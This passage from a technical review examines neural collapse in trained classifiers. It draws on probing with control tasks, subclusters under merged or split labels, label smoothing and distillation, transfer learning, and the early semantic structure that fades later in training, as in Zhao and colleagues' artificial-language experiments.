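| oak (fitted) | −1.33 | −1.6 |
| dog (held out) | 0 | 0.8 |
| fern (held out) | 0 | −0.8 |

Both probes classify cat and oak perfectly, but only the one on the nested simplex also classifies dog and fern correctly. The score for dog is 3α − 1, which is positive when α is above 1/3. At α = 0.34 the score would be only 0.02, so the size of the scores is worth reporting as well as the accuracy.

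### Control tasks

Random labels provide a second check. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

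On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra hidden layer reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good if judged by accuracy alone. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), so the comparison between layers also depends on which measure is used.

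If each class counts as a word, a linear probe fitted to all classes of a simplex has a selectivity of zero, because real and random groupings are equally easy to fit. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can do no better than chance on random tags for words it hasn't seen. A good test of a network's geometry would therefore fit probes to real and shuffled groupings and compare them on held-out classes. Both would be at chance in a simplex, but the real grouping would do better in a clearly nested geometry.

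*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that control tasks may be unrealistically simple, because they always give a word the same tag, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. This objection doesn't affect shuffled groupings of classes, since each class has only one label in the real grouping too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe, after finding that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights. The simplex supports this point, since the arrangement of its vectors is what lets a probe fit every random grouping.

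A control also has to preserve anything else a probe might rely on. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from a language model's internal vectors. Some positions in the text have higher success rates, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

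### Whether readable information is enough

These results also bear on premise 6, that interpretability needs relations between classes to be present in the representations. One objection is that interpretability needs only information that a probe can read. A probe for "animal" fitted to all 1,000 ImageNet classes would work perfectly on a fully collapsed network, which is enough for someone who only wants to know when the network has classified something as an animal.

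The knowledge that cats and dogs are animals comes from the person who labelled the classes. The network's vector only identifies the class, and a lookup table applied to the network's output would give the same result. Hewitt and Liang observe that, given enough training data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. By that standard, the pixels of a photograph represent "animal" as well as any layer of the network. Requiring the probe to be linear is a stricter test for pixels, but on a simplex "animal" is still no easier to read than an arbitrary list of classes.

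The objection therefore succeeds only for known properties of a fixed list of classes. A researcher looking for unlabelled categories has no targets to fit, and one who fits a probe to familiar classes often wants it to work on unfamiliar ones. Both need the geometry to contain relations that are not already in their labels, so premise 6 holds for them. Even high probe accuracy on the classes used to fit the probe is therefore no evidence against collapse.

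## Similarity that survives in the variation within classes

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with random labels was only a weak test of premise 1, that the labels alone fix the geometry. A stronger test uses labels that conflict with the content of the images in a known way. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) reports two such tests, one that gave unlike images the same label and one that gave similar images different labels.

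### Five labels for ten kinds of image

For the first test they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The pairs come from the dataset's class numbering and are unrelated to meaning. They trained a ResNet-18 on this dataset, Coarse CIFAR-10, until it made no training errors. They confirmed that, as the theory predicts, the features collapsed into five clusters whose centres approached a simplex.

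They then computed the average squared distance between the features of every two original classes and plotted the distances as a ten-by-ten grid, with darker squares for shorter distances. The main diagonal compares each original class with itself. Two lines parallel to it compare the two members of each pair, such as dog and airplane. If only the labels mattered, all three lines would be equally dark, and if only the content mattered, the main diagonal alone would be dark. The trained network produced all three lines, but the main diagonal was clearly darker and had appeared earlier in training. Features of dogs were therefore closer to those of other dogs than to those of airplanes, even though the labels gave the network no reason to distinguish dogs from airplanes.

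This difference remained after 1,000 passes over the data. The two original classes in a pair still formed visible subclusters in a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close.

Such plots can exaggerate small gaps, so Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the original labelling they could recover. Within each of the five classes, they used t-SNE and k-means to split the training features into two clusters, without using the original labels. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the ten resulting clusters and tested it on the original ten-class test set. Because the clusters weren't matched to the original classes, they tried every possible matching and reported the best result.

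The probe classified more than 93% of test images correctly, nearly as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the network had collapsed exactly, its features would only narrow each image down to two classes, and guessing between them would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Yang and colleagues found the effect in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Its strength depended on the learning rate and on weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

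### Why a small residual can be easy to read

These subclusters are consistent with neural collapse. NC1 is the trend towards zero of the variation among features of the same class, and some of that variation remains after any finite training run. Unconstrained features models don't predict how the remaining variation is arranged.

A probe can separate subclasses using even a tiny residual. Suppose the five class means have length 1, so that they are 1.58 apart. Within the class that combines dogs and airplanes, the dogs are centred 0.02 to one side of the class mean and the airplanes 0.02 to the other, with a random scatter of 0.002 along that line. The variance within the class is then about 1/2,500 of the variance between classes, and a plot of all five classes would show five dots. But the boundary halfway between dogs and airplanes is ten standard deviations from each centre, so a probe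 would almost never confuse the two.

On harder datasets, considerable variation remains within classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is around 10⁻⁴ for MNIST but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets (Waterbirds and CelebA) and in the language model BERT on two text datasets (CivilComments and MultiNLI). It found no strong evidence of collapse on any of them within the usual number of training steps. The features of networks trained in the ordinary way may therefore have hardly collapsed.

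### When the subclasses resemble each other

An airplane and a dog have little in common, so a network may need separate features to recognise each. To test more natural groups, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100. Some subclasses now merged. In one vehicle superclass, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from them. Among invertebrates, crabs and lobsters also mixed, but the other three subclasses were more distinct. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better.

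The residual therefore reflects degrees of similarity, but it loses the finest distinctions first, so a bicycle and a motorcycle might be indistinguishable in it.

Two theorems may explain why the results depend on how much the subclasses share. Yang and colleagues considered four Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1. They trained a network with one hidden layer on this data by gradient descent, starting from small random weights. They proved that, under certain conditions on the noise, the dimension and the number of examples, hidden-layer vectors from the same cluster end up much closer together than vectors from different clusters with the same label.

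Each neuron starts slightly more aligned with one of the two cluster centres than the other. With the activation function in the proof, an alignment grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, so this difference widens and different neurons come to respond to different clusters. However, the theorem applies after a set number of steps, and its loss function approximates the usual logistic loss only while the network's outputs are small. The theorem therefore explains how the subclusters form, but not why they would survive long after training error reaches zero.

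Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable result for data with a shared feature in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* In their model, an image consists of patches. Some contain a feature common to the whole superclass, such as the shape of a cat's ears, some contain a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest are noise. They proved that a two-layer network trained only on superclass labels learns the common feature well but not the subclass features, because the common feature occurs far more often and is enough to get the labels right. This network therefore makes many errors on test images that lack the common feature, such as a close-up of fur, while a network trained on subclass labels makes almost none.

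The two theorems are compatible, because the clusters in Yang and colleagues' proof have no common feature for the network to use. The clusters within real superclasses share some features but not all. Hong and colleagues also pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet, with labels from different levels of the WordNet hierarchy. After fine-tuning, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose with the number of pretraining classes, so pretraining with coarse labels does seem to make the network lose useful detail.

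### One kind of image under two labels

Coarse CIFAR-10 shows that labels do not determine individual features. But premise 1 is about class means, and the five class means approached a simplex as predicted. Yang and colleagues' second test is more relevant to the premise. They randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two halves with different labels, which gave 20 classes. In a simplex, the means of the two cat halves would be as far from each other as from the mean of either truck half.

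Early in training, the features formed ten clusters instead of 20, with both halves of each original class together. By the end, the halves had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to other classes. Since the labels don't indicate which classes were split from the same original, this remaining closeness must come from the images.

Premise 1 is therefore false for this network's class means, at least after an ordinary amount of training. The trend was still in the direction the theory predicts, and longer training might bring the network closer to a simplex. Nothing visible distinguishes the two halves of a class, so the network can separate them only by memorising individual images.

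### What a probe can read and what the classifier uses

Even if a probe can recover the difference between dogs and airplanes from a collapsed network, the network's classifier may not use it. A feature affects the network's decision only through the class scores. In a network that has collapsed to five classes, the classifier vectors span only four dimensions. ResNet-18 features have 512 dimensions, so a feature can move in 508 perpendicular directions without changing any score, and a probe can use those directions as well as the other four.

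The usual measure of NC1 also leaves out variation within a class that is perpendicular to all the class means, however large it is. The measure is the trace of Σ_W Σ_B† divided by the number of classes, where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudoinverse. Σ_B† is zero in every direction in which the class means do not vary, so the perpendicular variation adds nothing to the trace. The grid of distances does include this variation, because it uses all 512 dimensions.

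Similarity can also be present in the scores without affecting the decision. Suppose a network shown a photograph of a dog scores "cat" 8 below "dog" and "truck" 12 below "dog". The network answers "dog", and the cross-entropy loss is already about 0.0003, so further training does little to make the two wrong scores equal. But anyone who reads the scores can tell that this dog looks more like a cat than like a truck.

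### Label smoothing and distillation

Distillation makes practical use of this information by training a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from these probabilities how much the dog in each photograph resembles a cat, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone. If the teacher had collapsed exactly, it would give every training image of a dog the same probabilities, with all wrong classes equally likely, and the student would gain nothing over training on labels.

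Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, observed something close to this a year before neural collapse was named. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when every wrong score is exactly ln 91, or about 4.5, below the correct one. The scores of the dog photograph above, with gaps of 8 and 12, are no longer good enough, because the gaps are too large and unequal.

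Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and projected the features of their images onto the plane through the three classifier vectors. Label smoothing turned the broad clusters formed by the classes into much tighter ones, arranged in a regular triangle.

Their clearest example used two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, and a fish, the tench. Without smoothing, the two kinds of poodle were close together, and there was a continuous range between the poodles and the tench, so one could tell how tench-like each poodle was. Smoothing almost completely removed this information. Accuracy on ImageNet was 80.9% both with and without smoothing, so the classifier did not need the information.

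A student did need this information. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Replacing dropout with smoothing changes two things at once, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that smoothing made the student worse. A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, avoids this problem by using a student trained directly on smoothed labels as the baseline. Students of ordinary teachers did better than this baseline, while students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better and sometimes worse.

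Müller and colleagues also estimated how well a network's scores identify the input image. They took 300 training images of airplanes and 300 of dogs and measured the mutual information between the identity of the image and the difference between its "airplane" and "dog" scores. This would be log 600 if the score difference identified every image, and log 2 if it identified only the class. It rose quickly at the start of training, then fell slowly, especially with label smoothing, and stayed slightly above log 2. Because the measurement covers only the airplane and dog scores, it shows that images become harder to tell apart by those scores, but not whether a dog's resemblance to a cat is lost.

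Later papers disagreed about how harmful this is for distillation. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) accepts that broad clusters contain more information, but argues that tightening them also moves similar classes further apart, which makes those classes easier to distinguish. It concludes that smoothing the teacher does not harm the student's predictions.

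*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) attributes much of the disagreement to temperature, the number that divides the scores in distillation before they are converted to probabilities. A high temperature gives more weight to the differences between wrong classes. With a smoothed teacher, it caused the student's features to drift towards those of similar classes. The harm therefore depends on the temperature as well as on how the teacher was trained.

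### Class separation and transfer

Transfer learning discards the old classifier and fits a new one for different classes, so it can use everything in the features, whereas distillation can use only the similarity present in the classifier's scores. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared nine ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training eight networks each way. They then kept the features fixed and fitted linear classifiers to eight other image datasets.

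They also measured class separation, defined as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

where distance is 1 minus the cosine between two features. It reaches 1 when all features of a class point in the same direction, as they do in a fully collapsed network. Four of the nine methods show the pattern. Cosine softmax, the third, is a version of cross-entropy that uses only the angles between features and classifier vectors and ignores their lengths.

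| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Accuracy on Food-101 | Accuracy on Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% |

The networks are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the ones with more class separation transfer much worse. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

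Losses may differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature within cosine softmax. The temperature limits how far apart the scores can be, so at a higher temperature the network must align its features more exactly to make a confident prediction. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770 and lowered accuracy on Stanford Cars from 38.6% to 25.7%. The features had evidently lost information that helped distinguish car models but made no difference to ImageNet accuracy.

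Oxford-IIIT Pets was an exception, because slightly more separation helped there, but it fits the same explanation. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so converting the ImageNet network's predictions into breeds gives 71.2% accuracy. A fully collapsed network could also do this, because the conversion requires only the predicted class of each image. This method was much less accurate on the other datasets.

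### Recent attempts to control the loss

*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirms that label smoothing harms transfer but questions whether the harm is unavoidable. The paper compares several methods of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using linear probes to measure transfer to CIFAR-10. Smoothing reduced the average distance within classes from 0.311 to 0.263 and transfer accuracy from 81.4% to 74.6%.

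They traced part of the problem to images the network misclassifies. Smoothing amounts to penalising the gap between the correct class's score and the average score. If another class already has the highest score, lowering the correct one makes the mistake worse. Their method, MaxSup, penalises the highest score instead, whichever class it belongs to. It kept transfer accuracy at 81.0% and reached 77.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.9% for smoothing.

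Their results also complicate the link between class separation and transfer. MaxSup separated classes more than label smoothing did, with an R² of 0.519 on training images compared with 0.469, yet it transferred much better. Distance within classes doesn't reliably predict transfer either. A third method, which penalises the size of all scores, preserved more of this distance (0.284) than label smoothing did but had the worst transfer accuracy, at 72.4%. Transfer presumably depends on which differences within classes survive, which a single average can't show.

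MaxSup doesn't prevent neural collapse itself. When the network classifies an image correctly, the highest score is the correct class's score, so MaxSup and label smoothing apply the same penalty. The two losses are therefore identical once the network makes no training errors. Any advantage of MaxSup must come from the errors made before that point, which training on ImageNet usually never reaches.

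Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to get the benefits of both collapsed and uncollapsed features from one network. To discourage collapse in the encoder, the main part of the network, they added a loss term that pushes each feature away from its nearest neighbour. To encourage collapse after the encoder, they added two layers with fixed weights in the form of a simplex. In a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, classifiers for eight other datasets had an average error rate of 41.9% using the encoder's features and 66.4% using the collapsed ones. The collapsed features worked better for recognising the original classes and for detecting images that belonged to none of them.

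It is less clear that preventing collapse caused the improvement in transfer. The encoder lowered the transfer error by 7.7 percentage points compared with an ordinary VGG network, but the gain was only 0.05 points for a small vision transformer. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalization, which rescales activations using the other images in a batch, with a method that treats each image separately. This change alone lowered the transfer error by 10.1 points in VGG. It also weakened collapse, so it is hard to tell whether transfer improved because of the weaker collapse or because of the new normalization itself.

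Information that disappears from the last layer may still be present in earlier layers. In Kornblith and colleagues' ResNets, the choice of loss noticeably affected only the last third of the layers. When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset instead of keeping its features fixed, all nine methods had average accuracies between 85.1% and 86.4%.

*Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026), which matches brain signals to the vectors of image networks, offers similar evidence. Adding a trainable linear map raised accuracy from 28.8% to 67.7% for the intermediate layers of a ResNet-50 but hardly helped for the final layer. The paper attributes this difference to collapse. However, the comparison shows only that a linear map could not recover the missing structure, and does not establish what removed it.

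## Semantic structure that appears early in training and later fades

Premise 2 is that training reaches the optimum of the loss, but Papyan and colleagues measured only a trend toward it, which does not determine the geometry earlier in training. Several studies have found that networks first separate broad groups of classes, such as animals and artifacts, and only later the classes within each group. If training stops partway, the network could therefore have semantic geometry even though the simplex has a lower loss.

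### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli proposed a theory of this order of learning before neural collapse was discovered, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). They wanted to explain, among other things, why children usually distinguish broad categories before narrow ones. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear operations between them. Such a network can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently.

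Their network has two layers of weights. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network has to output the item's properties, such as "can fly". The hidden layer between them produces a vector for each item, which plays the role of a feature. Learning depends on a table of how often each item occurs with each property. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into components. Each component links a contrast between items to the properties that go with it, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for.

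Take a slightly extended version of their example, with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move and both plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The contrast between animals and plants then has a singular value of √3, or 1.73, while the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a singular value of 1. (One more component describes the average item and doesn't separate any of them.)

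If training starts from small random weights, the strength a of each component grows from near zero to its singular value s according to

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ,

where τ depends on the learning rate. The growth is proportional to a because each layer can learn a component only as fast as the other layer transmits it. A component therefore stays weak for a long time and then rises quickly. If it starts at a small strength ε, learning it takes a time of about

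(τ/s) · ln(s/ε).

The network therefore learns components with larger singular values first. With ε = 0.001, it learns to separate animals from plants in about 62% of the time it needs to separate the canary from the salmon. In a network with a single layer of weights, the learning time is τ · ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s, so all the distinctions appear at about the same time.

Partway through training, the deep network's hidden vectors for canary and salmon nearly coincide, far from those of the two plants. At this stage the network represents the salmon only as an animal. Half of the animals in the example can fly, so the network's output for "the salmon can fly" rises towards 1/2 before falling back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

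They also showed that this order holds beyond small examples. They generated data from a branching tree, in which properties pass from parent to child and occasionally change. Broader distinctions in such data have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns them before finer ones.

### The same theory with one-hot labels

In this theory the hierarchy is in the targets, because the network has to output properties that several items share. A classifier's one-hot labels contain no hierarchy, so any hierarchy has to come from the inputs. Reversing the example shows what difference this makes. The network now receives the list of properties and has to name the item.

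The table of correlations is the same as before with rows and columns exchanged, so it has the same singular values. While the weights are small, learning depends only on this table, and the contrast between animals and plants again grows fastest. But the network must now produce four equally distinct outputs. Each component grows at a rate proportional to a·s·(1 − a·s), so its strength settles at 1/s instead of s, and the weaker contrasts partly catch up.

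If all components start with a strength of 0.001, the between-group share (α) of the hidden vectors for animals and plants begins at 0.6, its value in the inputs. It rises to about 0.92 as the network learns to tell animals from plants, then falls to 0.46 as the network learns the individual items, still above the 1/3 of a simplex.

Even this minimal classifier therefore has a semantic stage that later fades. It does not fade completely, because squared loss depends only on the outputs, and many arrangements of the hidden vectors can produce the right ones. Mixon and colleagues' free vectors could also be arranged in many ways when nothing penalised their length.

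### Superclasses in ImageNet

Large image classifiers learn in the same order. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin trained four networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes: two ResNets, a vision transformer and MobileNet-V3, a compact convolutional network. They used WordNet to group the classes into three superclasses: 398 kinds of animal, 522 kinds of artifact and 80 others. They did not use these superclasses in training, but checked whether each network's predicted class belonged to the right one. For comparison, they also divided the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes.

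By the end of training, ResNet-50's predictions matched the correct class for 79% of test images, the correct superclass for 97.7% and the correct random group for 87.6%. About 89% of its wrong answers were therefore in the right superclass, compared with 41% in the right random group. The other networks had similar results.

The difference in speed was larger. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the real superclasses after 6 epochs (passes over the training data) and on the random groups after 64. Finer groupings took longer. For images of animals alone, the number of epochs needed was:

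| Number of groups | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

Guessing is easier when there are fewer groups, but each row compares the real taxonomy with random groups of the same sizes, so the odds of guessing correctly are the same for both. The real taxonomy's advantage shrinks as the groups become smaller.

Malashin and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, though it was weaker, perhaps because each superclass has only five classes. They also found it when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to sort texts from DBPedia, an encyclopaedic database, into 14 classes.

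Experiments did not support two simpler explanations. The first is that networks learn coarse visual patterns first and need only those to recognise an animal. If so, blurring the images should do less harm to superclass recognition early in training than later, but it did not. The second is that the early layers, which converge sooner, are enough to recognise superclasses. However, linear probes on these layers were always less accurate than probes on the last layers, for both superclasses and classes.

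### From accuracy to distances

Malashin and colleagues also tested whether the class means in ResNet-50 were arranged by meaning, since a network could confuse cats with dogs early in training even if they were not. They correlated the number of steps between two classes in WordNet with the distance between the classes' features in the network. For the top layers, the correlation rose steeply in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then began to decline.

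The distances were computed after the features had been passed through UMAP, which maps vectors into fewer dimensions and rescales distances according to how crowded each region is. The correlation can therefore show that distances follow WordNet, but not how far the class means are from a simplex.

Measurements of classifier vectors give more direct evidence. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, trained six networks for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each class, they tracked the average cosine between its classifier vector and those of the 5% of classes most similar to it. This average rose to a peak after about 15 epochs in convolutional networks and 40 in vision transformers. During the same period, the cosines quickly became aligned with similarities from WordNet. The most similar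 vectors then moved apart again, towards right angles, which are nearly the angles of a simplex with many classes. Filus and Żarski report that the similarities eventually stabilised, so the movement towards equal angles slowed or stopped.

### Collapse measured for superclasses

Both studies used data augmentation, so neither ResNet-50 nor the Mini-ImageNet networks were trained under the conditions for collapse. Malashin and colleagues therefore also trained a ResNet-152 for 350 epochs without augmentation, using Papyan and colleagues' settings. They then tested for collapse in both the 1,000 classes and the three superclasses.

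Three of the four properties appeared earlier for superclasses than for classes: features moved closer to their superclass mean (NC1), superclass means aligned with the averaged classifier vectors (NC3), and the network's decisions came to match the nearest superclass mean (NC4). However, the superclass means never approached a simplex.

That failure is weak evidence about whether the class means had collapsed, because the superclass means would fail the test even in a fully collapsed network. The three groups are very unequal in size, and in a perfect simplex, smaller groups have centres further from the overall average. The centre of the 80 miscellaneous classes would be 3.5 times as far out as the centre of the 522 artifacts. The cosines between the three centres would be −0.85, −0.31 and −0.24, whereas a simplex of three vectors has −0.5 for every pair.

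Malashin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with the original recipe for neural collapse. When they plotted the features of individual images at the end of training, each class formed an isolated cluster and the hierarchy was not visible. But when they plotted only the class means, related classes were still close together, though less clearly than earlier in training. They suggest that averaging removes noise that hides the hierarchy in the first plot, and they expect the hierarchy to disappear altogether in a larger network trained for longer.

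### The puzzle of unique contexts

There is some doubt about whether the decline in image networks would continue to a full simplex, because nobody knows exactly how similar the inputs are or how much longer training would have to last. Zhao and colleagues removed this doubt by designing artificial languages, so that they knew every similarity in advance and could train for as long as they liked.

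They started with a puzzle about language models. Short contexts recur with different next words, but a context of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so the training text pairs it with a single next word. This amounts to a one-hot label. Collapse theory then predicts that the representations of any two contexts with different next words will be equally far apart, whatever the contexts mean. Yet a trained model evidently represents the fact that "Mary broke the" should be followed by a rigid, inanimate, medium-sized object.

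Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three languages. In each, the model reads an input and predicts one word, which is its label:

| Language | Inputs | Labels (K) | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 800 | 8 | One of two colours and one of four shapes |
| Sentence template | 10,000 | 100 | One of ten subject categories and one of ten verb categories |
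| Branching grammar | 2,000 | 16 | The category of a word picked out by the sentence's tree structure |

A typical input in the first language consists of an ID number, "dark red" and "small circle", and its label is "red circle". Each input has a different ID, so no context repeats. The inputs never contain plain "red" or "circle", only variants such as "dark red" and "light red". The model has to learn that these variants belong together, and nothing in the labels indicates that "red circle" is related to "red square".

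The second language is more like English. A subject and a verb together limit the possible objects, much as "the cat devoured the" makes "tuna" more likely than "cookie". Some verb categories are also far more common than others. In the third language, brackets mark the structure of each sentence, and the word that limits the next word can be anywhere in the sentence. The two words are related by c-command, which linguists use to explain, for example, which noun a pronoun can refer to.

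### The early peak and the later decline

For each language, Zhao and colleagues built two templates, each a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. In the semantic template, the entry is the number of attributes the two inputs share. In the simplex template, it is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise. During training, they repeatedly computed the Gram matrix of the last-layer features and correlated it with both templates. (For the second language, they replaced the simplex with the arrangement that collapse theory predicts for unbalanced classes.)

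In all three languages, the correlation with the semantic template peaked early in training and then declined, while the correlation with the simplex template continued to increase. In the first language, the semantic pattern was clear after 30 epochs, and some models had a peak correlation with it close to 1. After 10,000 epochs, the pattern was close to the simplex.

In the first language, even a complete collapse would leave a semantic correlation of about 0.71, so the decline looks smaller than it is. The correlation for pairs with different labels, which avoids this problem, also rose early and fell later. The models therefore first arranged different labels by shared attributes and then lost much of that arrangement.

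The other two languages ended further from collapse. In the sentence template, differences between pairs with different labels were still visible after 10,000 epochs, and these differences did not exactly match the prediction for unbalanced classes. In the branching grammar, the semantic peak came later, and faint groups of related labels remained at the end.

### Width, depth and layers

In the first language, Zhao and colleagues varied the network width from 4 to 64 dimensions. The larger models came closer to the semantic template early in training and closer to the simplex later. This suggests that a lack of dimensions does not cause the semantic structure. A simplex of K classes needs K−1 dimensions, so a narrower network has to leave some labels closer together than others. If that were the cause, semantic structure should be weakest in wide networks.

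Lack of space can still make the structure last longer. In the branching grammar, models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of their semantic arrangement than wider ones. A simplex of 16 labels can't fit in 8 dimensions but just fits in 16, so space can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the grammar is harder to learn, which favours the simpler semantic arrangement. Depth had less effect than width in both the second and third languages.

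The last layer is also where collapse is strongest. In the colour and shape language, earlier and intermediate layers could keep a clear semantic arrangement while the last layer moved towards the simplex. In the other two languages, the upper layers often had both patterns, with labels grouped by category and well separated from each other. The middle layers of a network may therefore contain semantic relations that have mostly disappeared from the last layer, which is the one the theory applies to.

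### A bag-of-words model of the two stages

Zhao and colleagues propose the spherical bag-of-words model to explain why this happens. Transformers are too complicated for a proof, and an unconstrained features model ignores the content of the inputs. In the spherical bag-of-words model, each token has a vector. The feature of an input is the sum of its token vectors, rescaled to length 1, and a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss predicts the label from this feature.

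The sum makes inputs depend on each other. When training improves the prediction for one red circle, it changes the vectors for that input's ID, for "red" and for "circle". No other input has that ID, but changing the vector for "red" also moves every other red input, including the red squares.

Their first theorem makes this precise for a single step of gradient descent, with the classifier vectors fixed in a simplex. It assumes that at the start the network gives all labels nearly equal probability, that the sums of token vectors have nearly the same length, and that features are almost unrelated to their correct classifier vectors. The step then changes the unscaled features of each label by approximately the corresponding column of

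W (I + m BᵀB),

multiplied by a constant. Here W contains the classifier vectors, I is the identity matrix and m is the number of inputs per label. BᵀB is a table of how many attributes each pair of labels shares. The ID tokens contribute the term I, which treats all labels alike. The shared tokens contribute m BᵀB, which has more weight because all m inputs of a label push the same token vectors in the same direction.

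With two colours, four shapes and five inputs per label, the imbalance is already large. The axis that separates red from blue accounts for 55% of the variation that the first step adds between labels. The three axes that separate the shapes account for 45%, and the three for particular combinations of colour and shape account for only 0.4%. In a simplex, all seven axes have equal variation, so the shares would be 14%, 43% and 43%.

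The second theorem shows that if gradient descent reaches a global minimum at the end of training, the features form an exact simplex. The proof uses the ID tokens, which give every input its own vector. Adjusting that vector can move the input's feature anywhere, so the model has the same possible solutions as an unconstrained features model. The best position for each feature is then exactly in line with its label's classifier vector, and the shared tokens no longer affect that position.

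Together, the two theorems explain how a network can organise its inputs by meaning early in training even though its optimum does not depend on meaning. The first theorem covers one step and the second assumes that training converges, so neither describes the steps in between. Zhao and colleagues simulated these by training the model for 100,000 steps on 40 inputs, and found the same early peak and later decline as in the transformers. This happened with both fixed and trained classifier vectors, though training the classifier delayed the change.

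### Why normalisation matters

Rescaling the features to length 1 is essential to the second theorem. Zhao and colleagues report that without it, the same model keeps its semantic geometry even at convergence. The likely reason is that if lengths can vary, once a semantic arrangement classifies every input correctly, making the features longer keeps lowering the loss, and the pressure to equalise the angles becomes very weak. If every feature has length 1, only better angles can lower the loss further.

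The reversed example of the four organisms ended with an α of 0.46 for a related reason, as it did not limit the length of its hidden vectors. Real networks usually limit this length with a penalty on large weights or a normalisation layer. Zhao and colleagues regard their rescaling as a stand-in for layer normalisation, which transformers apply just before the classifier. Whether a network's semantic stage is temporary may therefore depend on how strictly the network controls the length of its vectors.

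The model is limited as an account of language because it adds up token vectors without regard to their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore have the same feature (apart from any ID). The model can't represent the branching grammar, although the transformers went through the same stages with that grammar.

### Relations between labels and variation within a label

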